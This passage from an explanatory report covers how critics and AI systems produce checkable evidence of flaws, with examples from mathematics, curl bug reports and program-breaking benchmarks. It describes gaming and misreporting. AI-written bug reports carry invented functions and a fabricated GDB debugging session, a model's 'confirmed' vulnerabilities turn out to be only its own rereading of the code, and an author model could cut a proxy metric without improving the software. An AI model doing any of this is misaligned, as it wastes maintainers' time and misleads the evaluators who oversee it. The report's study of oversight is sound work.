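A flaw can be easy to demonstrate even if people would not find it on their own. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common kind of security vulnerability that no person knows about. People could not label code as having it, so a model trained on their labels would not learn to avoid it. But they might be able to confirm the vulnerability once a critic pointed it out, most simply by running an attack that makes the program crash.

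A small change in an accusation can determine whether something short can prove it. If a report misquotes page 12 of a source, the critic can show the evaluator that page. But if the accusation is that nothing in the source supports the report's claim, one page isn't enough, because the accusation concerns every sentence in the source. Similarly, if the author model calls an 84-kilometre delivery route the shortest possible, a critic can refute this with a 79-kilometre route that makes the same stops. The evaluator only has to check the stops and add up the distances. But if the 84-kilometre route is the shortest and the author model says a shorter one exists, the critic has to rule out every alternative.

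### An average that cannot exist

Psychology articles often report the average of whole-number answers, such as ratings from 1 to 7. *The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) introduced a way to check whether such an average is possible (GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means).

Suppose a paper reports a mean of 5.19 from 28 people who each gave one whole-number answer. Their answers must add up to a whole number, so the true mean is a whole number divided by 28. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, so the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146. 145/28 is 5.179, which rounds to 5.18, and 146/28 is 5.214, which rounds to 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so the mean is impossible as reported.

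This is a good conversion because an evaluator can confirm the error with a pocket calculator, without seeing the data or knowing any psychology. The check is also a short proof that covers every case. On a seven-point scale, 28 people can answer in 7²⁸ ways, or about 5 × 10²³, and two divisions rule out all of them because the mean depends only on the total. Similarly, one line of wall can rule out every route through a maze.

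Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent articles in leading journals and found 71 that they could test. Of these, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several. Free software now runs this test and several related ones. Jung, Hussey and Elson report in *An overview of tools for detecting irregularities in reported summary statistics* that Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, will soon require forensic checks in all systematic health reviews.

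The arithmetic does not show why the figure is wrong. Someone may have mistyped 5.18 or invented the data. Or one of the 28 people may have skipped the question. The mean would then be right and the reported sample size wrong, because 140/27 is 5.185, which rounds to 5.19. A typo or a wrong sample size calls for a small correction, while invented data would discredit the whole article. To tell these explanations apart, the evaluator needs the data or an honest answer from the researchers.

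A failed test is also reliable only if its assumptions hold. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) lists five: the answers were whole numbers, the mean is a direct average of them, the sample size is right, the number of decimal places is known, and the researchers rounded in the usual way.

The second assumption caused trouble in a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic treated each man's attractiveness score as a single rating and found several impossible means. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of the means possible. The mean of 5.19 also becomes possible if each of the 28 people gave three ratings, because 84 ratings that total 436 have a mean of 5.19.

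Passing the test is weak evidence that a figure is correct. With 28 people, only 28 of every 100 two-decimal figures are possible, so the test would catch about 72% of wrong figures chosen at random. With 100 or more, practically every two-decimal figure is possible, so the test catches almost no wrong figures.

### Assumptions that a simulation can expose

Most statistical errors do not show up in the published figures alone. If researchers used the wrong method, a critic may have to rerun the analysis on the original data, which is often unavailable. A hidden assumption can be even harder to show, because the researchers may have calculated correctly but answered the wrong question.

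Studies of firearms examiners are an example. Examiners compare the marks on cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them, and researchers estimate the examiners' error rate by giving them test items with known answers. The estimate applies to real cases only if examiners treat tests like casework. They may not, because they can avoid the risk of an error by calling a comparison inconclusive.

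Suppose an examiner gets 90 easy comparisons right and 5 out of 10 hard ones wrong, for an error rate of 5%. If the same examiner is more careful in a test and calls all 10 hard comparisons inconclusive, the study will find no errors. *Data Simulation for Firearms Validity Studies* examines such problems more systematically. It simulates examiners of varying skill and comparisons of varying difficulty, with error rates set in advance, to examine how flaws in a study's design can produce misleading conclusions. Because the true error rate is known, an evaluator can see how far the study's estimate departs from it.

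Such a simulation shows that the conclusion depends on the assumption, but only evidence about real examiners can show that the assumption is false. Undark (2026) reported that examiners' results, including how often they called a comparison inconclusive, seemed to change depending on whether they knew they were being tested. Even with this evidence, an evaluator needs to follow some of the argument to see why a change in inconclusive answers casts doubt on a published error rate.

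### Flaws that resist conversion

A critic can sometimes use a short, checkable example to show a gap in a proof, even when the theorem is true. For example, a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even might write both numbers as 2k + 1 and add them to get 4k + 2. The numbers 3 and 5 show the gap, because no single value of k gives both. The proof covers only the case where the two numbers are equal.

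A short check that anyone can do does not work if the faulty step is unjustified but may be true. Xu and Zhou's *SAT requires exhaustive search* claims to prove something stronger than P ≠ NP. *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025) objects that the argument makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for the problem. Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, so they do not expect anyone to find a counterexample to it. A reader has to follow the argument to see that the assumption needs a justification and has none.

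The opposite claim, that P = NP, is easier to attack. *A Critique of Quigley's "A Polynomial Time Algorithm for 3SAT"* (DeJesse, Lyudovyk and Pai, 2025) examines a purported fast algorithm for 3-SAT, which would prove that P = NP. A single formula that the algorithm gets wrong would refute it. No single run can prove that an algorithm becomes too slow as its inputs grow, but a computer-checked proof sometimes can. Bernstein (2026) noted one such proof against a proposed quantum algorithm.

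When the author model claims that a solution exists, the evaluator can ask to see it. If the model reports that some timetable meets all 200 of a school's requirements, the evaluator can refuse to accept this until the model produces the timetable. A critic then needs to find only one broken requirement to show that the timetable fails. If the model cannot produce a timetable, the evaluator has good reason not to rely on the claim but has not shown that it is false, because a timetable may exist that the model failed to find.

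A fault that appears only on rare inputs is easier to demonstrate if the code reveals one of those inputs. While building their benchmark, Sinha and colleagues tried random inputs on 403 flawed programs for up to a minute each and found failing inputs for 58. Another 21 programs contained deliberate faults that appeared only when the input included one unlikely constant, perhaps as bait for contestants who earn points by breaking other people's programs. Random testing would almost never expose such a fault. If the constant were a 64-bit number, trying every value at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. But the planted code was easy to spot, and anyone who reads it can copy the constant into an input that triggers the fault. If the program checked a hash of the input instead, reading the code would reveal the fault but not an input that triggers it.

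Faults that lie in the future can also be easy to demonstrate. Some programs store the time as a 32-bit count of the seconds since 1970, which will overflow in January 2038. A critic can show the failure today by setting a test computer's clock forward. It is harder to demonstrate the flaw in a shop's software that repeats the same pricing rule in forty places. The software works now, and the problem will appear when someone changes the rule and misses a copy. The critic could make a trial change and count the files it affects, but the evaluator would still have to judge whether such changes are likely and how much they would cost. Saunders and colleagues warn that when outcomes are expensive or slow to observe, it is tempting to train models on a substitute measure. A count of affected files is one such substitute, and an author model could keep it low without making the software any easier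 to maintain.

Conflicts of values are different, because everyone may agree on the facts. Suppose an author model designs an appointment system for a hospital that cuts the average wait from 30 days to 25 but raises it from 40 days to 60 for patients in outlying villages. A critic can document both changes, and an evaluator can confirm them from the hospital's records. Whether the changes amount to a flaw depends on how much the longer waits matter compared with the shorter ones, which more figures can't settle. The group lacks the shared system that Laughlin and Adamopoulos put first on their list. If the hospital's specification had capped every district's average wait at 45 days, the same records would be a witness to the flaw.

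## What must the person checking still understand?

An evaluator can confirm a witness without understanding the work, but not without understanding anything at all. When a critic shows that the largest-product program fails on the list -10, -9, 1, 2, the evaluator has good reason to reject the program because they know five things:

- What the claim says: the program should return the largest product of any two numbers in the list.
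- Whether the input is allowed: the request covers any list of at least two numbers, including negative ones.
- What the right result would be: at least 90, since -10 × -9 = 90.
- Whether the demonstration really ran: the evaluator ran the program and saw it return 2.
- Whether the failure matters: whoever asked for the program may well use it on lists like this one.

For this program, each of these takes a few seconds to establish. Organizers of programming contests settle most of them in advance, but elsewhere any of the five can be the hard part of checking. The difficulty varies greatly, even between two counterexamples to well-known mathematical conjectures, both found by AI systems in 2026.

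### A counterexample that needs little more than fractions

A *polynomial map* takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, computing each output number using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The map is reversible if another polynomial map can recover every input from its output. A map that gives the same output for two different inputs cannot be reversible, because you can't tell from that output which input produced it.

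The *Jacobian determinant* of a map measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near a given point. Where it is not zero, the map is locally reversible, because it sends points very close to that one to different places. The *Jacobian conjecture*, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is that a polynomial map is reversible as a whole if its determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge announced a counterexample on social media in July 2026. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, and it was short enough to fit in the post.

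The map takes three numbers x, y and z and returns three numbers:

- first output: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- second output: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third output: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To see that it is not reversible, start with the point x = 1, y = −3/2, z = 13/2. Here xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and y² = 9/4. The outputs are:

- first: (−1/2)³ × 13/2 + 9/4 × (−1/2) × (−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
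- second: −3/2 + 3 × (−1/2)² × 13/2 + 3 × 9/4 × (−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- third: 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

At the point (0, 0, −1/4), x and y are both zero, so every term vanishes except the z in the first output, and the map again returns (−1/4, 0, 0). Two different points therefore give the same result. A third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), gives it too. This point differs from the first only in the signs of x and y, which leaves the first output unchanged and reverses the signs of the other two, which are both zero.

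So far the evaluator has only needed to work with fractions. But many maps send two points to the same place without contradicting the conjecture. Squaring, for example, sends both 3 and −3 to 9. It isn't a counterexample because the determinant of a map with one input is its slope, which for squaring is 2x and changes from point to point. To know that the conjecture applies to Alpöge's map, the evaluator has to confirm that its determinant is the same everywhere.

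This takes some calculus. One works out how fast each of the three outputs changes with each of the three inputs, then combines the nine results by a fixed rule. Where x and y are both zero, the nine results are simple:

| | Change with x | Change with y | Change with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second output | 3z | 1 | 0 |
| Third output | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The determinant of this square of numbers is −2, whatever z is. In general the nine results are long expressions, but when you multiply them out, everything cancels except −2. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) describes this as a direct computation, and a computer algebra program does it immediately.

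An evaluator who distrusts the algebra can also test the determinant at random points. Unlike random tests of a program, these tests put a guaranteed limit on the chance that a false claim passes. The mathematician Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the determinant of such a map is a polynomial of degree at most 18. If a polynomial of that degree is not −2 everywhere, and each coordinate of a test point is drawn at random from a million whole numbers, the chance that it equals −2 at that point is at most 18 in a million. A false claim would therefore pass two random tests less than once in three billion attempts.

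Mathematicians could soon rely on proof-checking software instead of their own algebra. Someone had already checked the counterexample in Lean by the time Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, woke up the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it separately in Isabelle, another proof-checking system. They confirmed that the determinant is −2 everywhere, that the map sends the three points to the same place, and that no polynomial map reverses it.

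Even then, a person has to understand what the claim says. Isabelle can guarantee that a conclusion follows from the definitions in a file, but somebody has to read those definitions and check that they express Keller's conjecture. Here the definitions are short. One defines a map whose determinant has the same non-zero value at every point, and another defines what it means for a second map to undo the first. Ramos and colleagues also proved that their rule for calculating slopes agrees with ordinary calculus, so a reader has less to take on trust. They had AI help in writing the proofs, but this doesn't affect the result because Isabelle checks every step.

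An evaluator who knows exactly what the claim says will also avoid reading too much into the counterexample. It refutes the conjecture in three dimensions and in every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions. Some mathematicians state it only for maps whose determinant is exactly 1, and someone used to that version might object that −2 is the wrong value. Ramos and colleagues dealt with this by multiplying the first output by −1/2, which changes the determinant to 1 and still sends the three points to the same output.

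Anyone who does the arithmetic can confirm that the demonstration works. Nobody has to judge whether this failure matters, because a single exception disproves a conjecture about every map. Tao has since explained geometrically why the example works, but an evaluator can reject the conjecture without understanding his explanation.

### A counterexample that needs a research paper

The *stable forking conjecture* is about dependence in model theory, a branch of logic that studies mathematical structures through the formal languages that describe them. In ordinary space, a vector depends on two others if it lies in the plane they span. Model theorists use a much more general notion of dependence, called *forking*, that applies to any *theory*, meaning a set of statements in a formal language. Forking behaves well in the theories they call *simple*. For instance, if a depends on b, then b depends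 on a.

A formula is *stable* if it cannot order an infinite sequence of objects the way "x is less than y" orders the whole numbers. In 1996 Hart, Kim and Pillay conjectured that whenever one thing depends on another in a simple theory, some stable formula accounts for the dependence. Freitag and Mutchnik (2026) disproved this in *A Counterexample to the Stable Forking Conjecture*.

Their counterexample is the theory of an infinite-dimensional vector space whose scalars are fractions from the quantum algebra of a random graph. Scalars are the quantities that multiply vectors, and here they are built from symbols, one for each point of the graph. Swapping two symbols in a product either leaves the product unchanged or changes its sign, depending on the links in the graph.

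This is shorter than Alpöge's three polynomials, but it leaves out how the theory describes its vector space, which decides whether the example works. Model theorists normally use one of two descriptions. If they treat multiplication by each scalar as a separate operation, every formula in this theory is stable and the conjecture holds. If they treat the scalars as objects with their own addition and multiplication, the theory is not simple and the conjecture does not apply to it. Freitag and Mutchnik chose a description between these two, in which formulas can multiply vectors by the graph's symbols but cannot refer directly to all the scalars that those symbols generate. An evaluator who missed this could do every later step correctly but be working on the wrong theory.

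The last step of the argument is surprisingly easy. Take four independent vectors v₀, v₁, v₂ and v₃. The graph has two sides, so let i be a point on one side and j a point on the other, with symbols Xᵢ and Xⱼ. From these, form two pairs of vectors:

- first pair: u = v₀ + Xᵢv₁ and t = v₂ + Xᵢv₃
- second pair: w = v₀ + Xⱼv₂ and z = v₁ + Xⱼv₃

The sums u + Xⱼt and w + Xᵢz both contain v₀, Xᵢv₁ and Xⱼv₂, so they can differ only in their final terms, XⱼXᵢv₃ and XᵢXⱼv₃. If the graph links i and j, the order of the symbols makes no difference, so the two sums are the same vector and the pairs depend on each other. If the graph does not link them, swapping the symbols changes the sign, and comparing coefficients shows that the planes spanned by the two pairs share only the zero vector.

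A random graph contains every finite pattern of links. So in a large enough version of the structure, we can choose a sequence of points on each side such that the i-th point on one side is linked to the j-th point on the other exactly when i is less than j. The dependence between pairs then arranges them in order. Stable formulas cannot do that, so none of them accounts for the dependence.

Someone who has taken a course in linear algebra could follow this calculation. But it refutes the conjecture only if the theory is simple and forking in this theory amounts to the kind of overlap that the calculation measures. To prove both, Freitag and Mutchnik used a theorem of Kim and Pillay, which says that if a notion of independence has nine particular properties, then the theory is simple and things are independent in this sense exactly when there is no forking. Freitag and Mutchnik first had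 to show that division by the scalars makes sense, which is not automatic when the order of multiplication matters. They then had to work out when two parts of the structure satisfy the same formulas, and prove the nine properties one at a time. Most evaluators would need a long education to check this.

Freitag and Mutchnik call their theorem "an AI-generated result". They asked ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) to construct a counterexample, in a detailed series of prompts that described the restrictions any counterexample would have to satisfy. They told it to use the Kim–Pillay theorem and steered it away from theories of finite rank, where Mutchnik's earlier work had left little room for a counterexample. They based their arguments on proofs the model generated, but they wrote the paper's proofs and worked out parts of the setup themselves, and used AI on the text only for proofreading. They doubt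 that anyone would have found the counterexample soon without generative AI.

Two specialists who had worked on the stable forking conjecture evaluated its counterexample, and they had to write out a paper's worth of proofs before anyone else could be sure it was right. For both this counterexample and the one to the Jacobian conjecture, a short calculation shows that the conjecture fails. The main difference is how much work it takes to show that the counterexample meets the conjecture's conditions. For the Jacobian conjecture this is a routine computation, while for the stable forking conjecture it takes up most of the paper. The length of a counterexample is therefore a poor guide to how much the evaluator has to understand.

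### A debugging session that never happened

In mathematics, an evaluator can redo a calculation from the page. But someone who reports a software flaw often sends a record of what happened on their own computer, and the evaluator has to find out whether the record is true.

The developers of curl have had more practice at this than most. curl is a free tool for transferring data over networks, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that up to 30 billion copies are in use in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. The project used to pay a bounty for reports of *vulnerabilities*, which are bugs that an attacker could exploit. Bounties ranged from $500 for a minor vulnerability to $10,000 for a critical one.

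*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a report that curl received in May 2025. The sender claimed to have found a new kind of attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. The report included a *proof of concept*, meaning code that is supposed to demonstrate the flaw, with setup instructions. It also included output from GDB, a tool that lets a programmer pause a running program and look at its internal state. Stenberg thought the report looked credible and later admitted that he spent far too much time on it. The function the sender blamed did not exist in curl, and the GDB session was fake.

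A real debugging session would have been good evidence, but a language model can write a transcript of one as easily as it can write an explanation. The evaluator has checkable evidence only after running the demonstration on their own copy of the program. In this case, they could have exposed the report even more simply by searching curl's source code for the function's name, which takes seconds and requires no knowledge of HTTP/3.

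Reports of this kind kept coming. Stenberg estimated that one report in six had once described a real security flaw, but by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 did, so the team had to examine far more reports to find each real flaw. He tried asking people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banning them did not work either, because they could open new accounts. The project ended its bounty on 1 February 2026.

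Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports* is guidance for people who sort incoming reports about Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome. It describes several kinds of bogus proof of concept. Some call functions that do not exist but plausibly could, some contain no code, and some come with a claim that the browser crashed but no record of the crash. It also warns that AI systems "invent, and then plausibly lie about, execution traces", the sequences of steps by which a program would reach the flaw.

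Chromium advises people sorting reports to skip the prose and go straight to the code. They should look up any documents the sender cites, judge whether the proof of concept looks as if it could work, and compare any crash record with the browser's source code. They should not believe that an attacker can reach a flaw unless the report contains a proof of concept or output from a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. These checks need some familiarity with the browser, but far less than following a long argument about how an attack might unfold. They are only a filter, since a careful fake could pass all of them, though it would still fail when somebody ran it.

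In his blog post *ignore the slop*, Stenberg writes that made-up reports to curl have practically disappeared since spring 2026. Almost every report now involves AI, and most are accurate, though much too long. Many include a good *reproducer*, a small program or set of steps that triggers the problem. Writing one used to be complicated for reporters, but now it takes "a prompt or two".

It is hard to say what caused the change. The project had ended its bounty in February, left HackerOne, the platform where people submitted reports, and returned to it in March, while AI models were also improving. Stenberg noted in early February that ending the bounty did not seem to be making much difference, so better models may well explain most of the change. CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop* provides some supporting evidence from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure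 company that tried Anthropic's model Mythos on 50 collections of its own code. Earlier models had found many of the same bugs but often could not show that anyone could exploit them, whereas Mythos wrote its own proofs of concept.

### Behaviour that the documentation allows

An evaluator who has a reproducer can be sure of what the program does. They still need to know what it should have done, and an AI system can be wrong about that even when it describes the program's behavior accurately.

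Anthropic considered Mythos so good at finding security flaws that it did not release the model to the public at first. It gave selected organizations early access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. In May 2026, someone with access used Mythos to scan 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent the curl project the results, which included five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

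curl's security team spent several hours on the five and accepted one, which it rated as low severity. It classed another as an ordinary bug. The remaining three were false positives, because they concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes. The word "confirmed" had meant less than it seemed to. According to the description of the method, the model had checked each finding by going back to the source code, so what it had confirmed was its own reading of the code.

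Running a test might not have helped with the false positives. A failing test does not show that a function is wrong if the function's documentation rules out the input, just as a crash on a single number does not show that the largest-product program is wrong. To recognize such a case, the evaluator has to know that the documentation exists and what curl's developers promise in it.

Documentation can also be the part that is wrong. In 2025 curl's developers received a list of possible problems that a researcher had produced with an AI code analyser. One concerned a function whose description said callers could leave out an argument, but the code would have crashed without it. Anyone could have confirmed the mismatch by comparing the description with the code, but that would not have shown which was wrong. The developers knew how the function was meant to work, so they decided the description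 was wrong and corrected it. Someone without that knowledge might have changed the code instead.

The Mythos scan also listed about twenty bugs that the model did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. Five findings are too few to support a general rate, and curl is an unusually hard target because its developers have tested it heavily. But the pattern fits Stenberg's wider experience that AI systems are now good at finding mistakes and less good at judging what kind they have found.

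### A real bug that is not a vulnerability

Stenberg writes that AI systems, like people who report flaws, are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at judging how severe a vulnerability is. In April 2026, curl confirmed about 15 or 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, roughly the same as the one in six before the flood of AI reports, but a much larger share than before described a real bug. So a report could describe a bug accurately, include a reproducer that worked the first time, and still be wrong that the bug was a vulnerability, which was the claim that made the report urgent.

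To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to know who can supply the input that causes the failure and what they would gain from it. Suppose a program crashes when its settings file contains a certain line. The crash is a nuisance if only the program's owner can edit the file, but if any website can add that line, strangers can crash the program whenever they like. The witness is the same in both cases, so running it does not show the evaluator which one applies.

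Some demonstrations work only because the person who wrote them did something that no attacker could do. Chromium's guidance mentions reporters who modify the browser so that it calls an internal function directly. This may well crash the browser, but an attacker who controls only a web page usually cannot call that function. GitHub, a code-hosting site that pays bounties for flaws in its own products, similarly wants reports of ways around its defences that affect users "without requiring them to actively trust malicious content".

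A flaw can be real and dangerous but impossible to reach. In September 2025, a security researcher correctly identified a security problem in a little-used part of curl. The developers did not class it as a vulnerability, because that part was already broken in another way that prevented anyone from reaching the flaw. Stenberg, whose team develops curl, puts this down to sheer luck. The report still led his team to remove the feature rather than rely on that luck lasting.

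GitHub now asks people who submit reports to do more of this work themselves. Jarom Brown, a security engineer there, wrote that an AI-assisted finding is welcome if someone has "verified, reproduced, and submitted" it with a working proof of concept. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* explains that a complete report must also show a concrete effect on security, which addresses whether the failure matters, not just whether the demonstration runs.

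The second is harder to enforce, because the person who sends the report may understand no more than the evaluator. Stenberg has described asking reporters questions and getting replies that plainly came from a chatbot. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, has asked people who find bugs with AI to also read the documentation and write a fix, instead of sending "a random report with no real understanding". Writing a fix at least requires the reporter to decide what the program should do.

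### How often the model is right, and who can tell

Anthropic has published separate figures on whether flaws exist and how much they matter. In its first update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that Mythos had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity. Experts then assessed 1,752 of these. Six independent security firms did most of the work, and Anthropic did a small part.

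| Experts' verdict on flaws that Mythos rated high or critical | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not a real vulnerability | 165 | 9.4% |

Mythos was therefore about three times as likely to overrate a real vulnerability as to report one that did not exist. This agrees with what Stenberg noticed, although the share of valid findings is far higher than the one in five that curl accepted. Part of the gap may come from who judged the findings. curl's own developers rejected three because they knew what they had promised in their documentation. An outside firm assessing hundreds of unfamiliar projects may not always know what each project's developers have promised, and could accept as a flaw what they would call intended behaviour.

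VulnCheck, a security company, doubts Anthropic's figures for this sort of reason. Five months into the project, Anthropic was claiming that 91.4% of the assessed findings were valid. In Anthropic's public ledger, VulnCheck counted 202 findings that developers had fixed, across 113 projects, and a larger number marked as withdrawn or as duplicates. This is a reasonable cause for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the rate is wrong. A duplicate is usually a real flaw that somebody else reported first, so the combined total of duplicates and withdrawn findings doesn't show how many were false. The number of fixes may also be low only because developers are busy.

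Outsiders cannot settle the matter by looking at the evidence, because most of it is secret. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complains that Anthropic refuses to release details and expects people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, because a working demonstration of an unfixed flaw also shows attackers how to exploit it. Anthropic (2026) therefore notifies a project's developers privately and gives them time to repair the flaw before publishing anything. The developers can run the demonstration, and they know best what their software should do. Everyone else has to judge the model by a percentage, which they can interpret only by trusting the people who decided which findings were valid.

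## How well can AI systems find counterexamples?

Researchers have used programming contests to measure how often an AI system can find a counterexample when one exists. Each problem statement specifies exactly which inputs a program must handle and what it must return, so a computer can check in seconds whether a given input proves a program wrong. A website called an *online judge* also runs every submitted program on a hidden set of tests.

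### Why breaking a program was harder than writing one

REFUTE, the benchmark that Sinha and colleagues released in February 2025, contains 324 wrong programs from the contest site Codeforces. The mistakes are subtle, and the typical program passed 17 tests before it failed one. A model reads the problem and the wrong program, then writes a short program that prints an input on which the wrong one fails. Writing a program lets the model produce inputs far too long to type out.

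The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini (high), found counterexamples for under 9% of the programs, although it could probably have solved nearly half (48.7%) of the problems itself. The researchers estimated the second figure from the model's contest rating, using the rule that a contestant has an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own.

When the researchers also gave the model a correct solution, its success rate rose only from 8.6% to 9.3%, so not knowing the right output does not seem to explain most of its failures. A correct solution can be used to find the right output for any input, but not to tell which input to try. Someone solving a problem can pick a method they know well, while someone trying to break a program has to follow the method its programmer picked, find the mistake, and build an input that makes the mistake change the final output. An input can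 have the troublesome feature and still produce the right result, as the list -1, -1, 1, 2 did for the largest-product program.

Programmers often avoid some of this reasoning by searching. They write a slow but simple solution, feed random inputs to it and the program being tested, and wait for the outputs to differ. The models rarely tried this. When Sinha and colleagues told them to, 35% of attempts ended with an input that did not work, usually because the model had made a mistake in the simple solution. Searching did not raise o3-mini's overall success rate, but the model used it to break programs it had failed to break before, about 6% of the benchmark.

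The gap between 9% and 48.7% is also partly due to how the researchers chose the programs. They excluded 58 that random inputs could break within a minute. If they had kept those and o3-mini had broken all of them, its success rate would have been about 23%.

Checking looks easier when the model does not have to produce a counterexample. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models could judge each step of their own solutions to very difficult mathematics problems. Models consistently judged a larger share of steps accurately than they had got right when solving the problems. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both, so these models must have rejected more wrong steps than right ones. But they only had to decide whether each step was right, which a model can do without being able to demonstrate an error to anyone else.

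### Results since then

A year after REFUTE, *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher success rates. The models looked for counterexamples to programs that had passed the tests in a public dataset but failed the official ones. DeepSeek V3.2 found them for 64.83% of the programs and GPT-5-Mini for 51.40%. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, DeepSeek V3.2's rate fell to 23.76%.

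The results depended partly on the system around the model, which ran the program on small inputs to test a guess about the flaw, then wrote code to produce a full-size input, and revised that code if the attack failed. The system also had a tool for programs that rely on hashing. Contestants often use much simpler hash functions than cryptographers do, and an attacker can exploit their arithmetic to construct two inputs with the same hash. Only about 0.4% of the programs were open to this attack, and the tool broke all of those.

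*Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses programs from the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese site where users can try to break programs that have already passed every test. Its benchmark, UOJ-Bench, has 479 "Easy" programs that failed the standard tests and 1,046 "Hard" ones that passed until a user found a failing input. REFUTE had only 42 programs of the Hard kind. Gemini 3 Pro broke 61.38% of the Easy programs and 44.17% of the Hard ones in a single try. With up to 100 tries per program, it broke 93 of a sample of 100 Hard programs. Repeated guessing doesn't take up the evaluator's time, because the computer discards inputs that don't work, but it is expensive to run. Xu and colleagues estimate that checking the site's roughly 100,000 submissions a year with AI models would cost about $100,000, compared with under $500 for ordinary judging.

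One of the seven programs that survived simplifies a network and then divides by a number it has built up along the way. It uses arithmetic in which multiples of 998,244,353 count as zero, and the programmer forgot that the divisor might be zero. The mistake is easy to state, but to trigger it an attacker has to design a whole network that makes the divisor one of those multiples. A person had managed this, but Gemini 3 Pro failed 100 times.

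UOJ-Bench also shows that breaking a program is sometimes easier than solving the problem. Gemini 3 Pro solved 80% of the medium-difficulty problems and broke 63% of the Hard programs written for them. On the most difficult problems, it solved only 19% but broke 31% of the programs. Being able to solve a problem did help, since the model broke 59.72% of the programs for problems it had solved and 29.70% for those it had not. Still, the second figure is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use AI systems to check more capable ones, because it shows that a model can find flaws in work it could not do itself.

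Models have also found faults that nobody knew about. Xu and colleagues randomly sampled 4,854 accepted programs from the Universal Online Judge, and the small open model GPT-OSS-120B found inputs that made 200 of them fail, with up to ten tries per program. The site sent out notices about some of the failing inputs that models had found, and several programmers read them and fixed their code. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) had five coding agents write tests for problems on AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, without showing them the programs to be tested. The tests exposed faults in 906 of 20,375 accepted programs.

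Deng, Li and colleagues report the highest rates in *Beyond the Verdict* (October 2026). They tested models on UOJ-Bench and on USACO-Judge, a new benchmark of 900 programs for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. A third of the new programs were correct, and the models had to decide for themselves whether each program was faulty. Across the two benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 found counterexamples for 75.69% of the faulty programs and GPT-5.5 for 81.51%. Each model had one try per program and could not run code.

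| Study | Faulty programs | Conditions | Highest share broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, REFUTE | 324 that random inputs did not quickly break | No correct solution supplied | 8.9% (o3-mini) |
| Shi and colleagues, CodeHacker | Passed a dataset's tests but failed the official ones | Several rounds, with tools | 64.8% (DeepSeek V3.2) |
| Xu and colleagues, UOJ-Bench Hard | 1,046 that passed until a user broke them | One try | about 59% (GPT-5.2) |
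| Deng and colleagues, UOJ-Bench Hard | The same 1,046 | One try, not told the program was faulty | 77.0% (GPT-5.5) |
| Deng and colleagues, USACO-Judge, harder problems | Written by people and AI models | One try, not told the program was faulty | 92.0% (GPT-5.5) |

The programs and the rules changed between the 9% and 81.51% results, so the rise does not measure progress. The Hard part of UOJ-Bench allows a fairer comparison, since two teams used the same 1,046 programs. GPT-OSS-120B found counterexamples to 20.17% of them in the first team's test and 20.07% in the second's, so the two tests seem to be about equally difficult. OpenAI's GPT-5 found counterexamples to 38%, GPT-5.2 to about 59% and GPT-5.5 to 77%. Much of the improvement is therefore real. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

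Models have also become much better at solving problems. An OpenAI system solved all five problems at the AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

When Claude Opus 4.8 failed to break a Hard program on UOJ-Bench, it was usually because it had not detected a flaw. It proposed an input for only 75% of the Hard programs, but about 90% of the valid inputs broke the program. On the harder USACO problems, it also rejected about a third of the programs that had passed every official test, and GPT-5.5 rejected about a fifth. A few of these may have had real faults that the tests missed, but an evaluator who relied on the verdicts alone would have rejected many sound programs. They could have avoided this by asking for an input and running it.

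### Training a model to supply evidence

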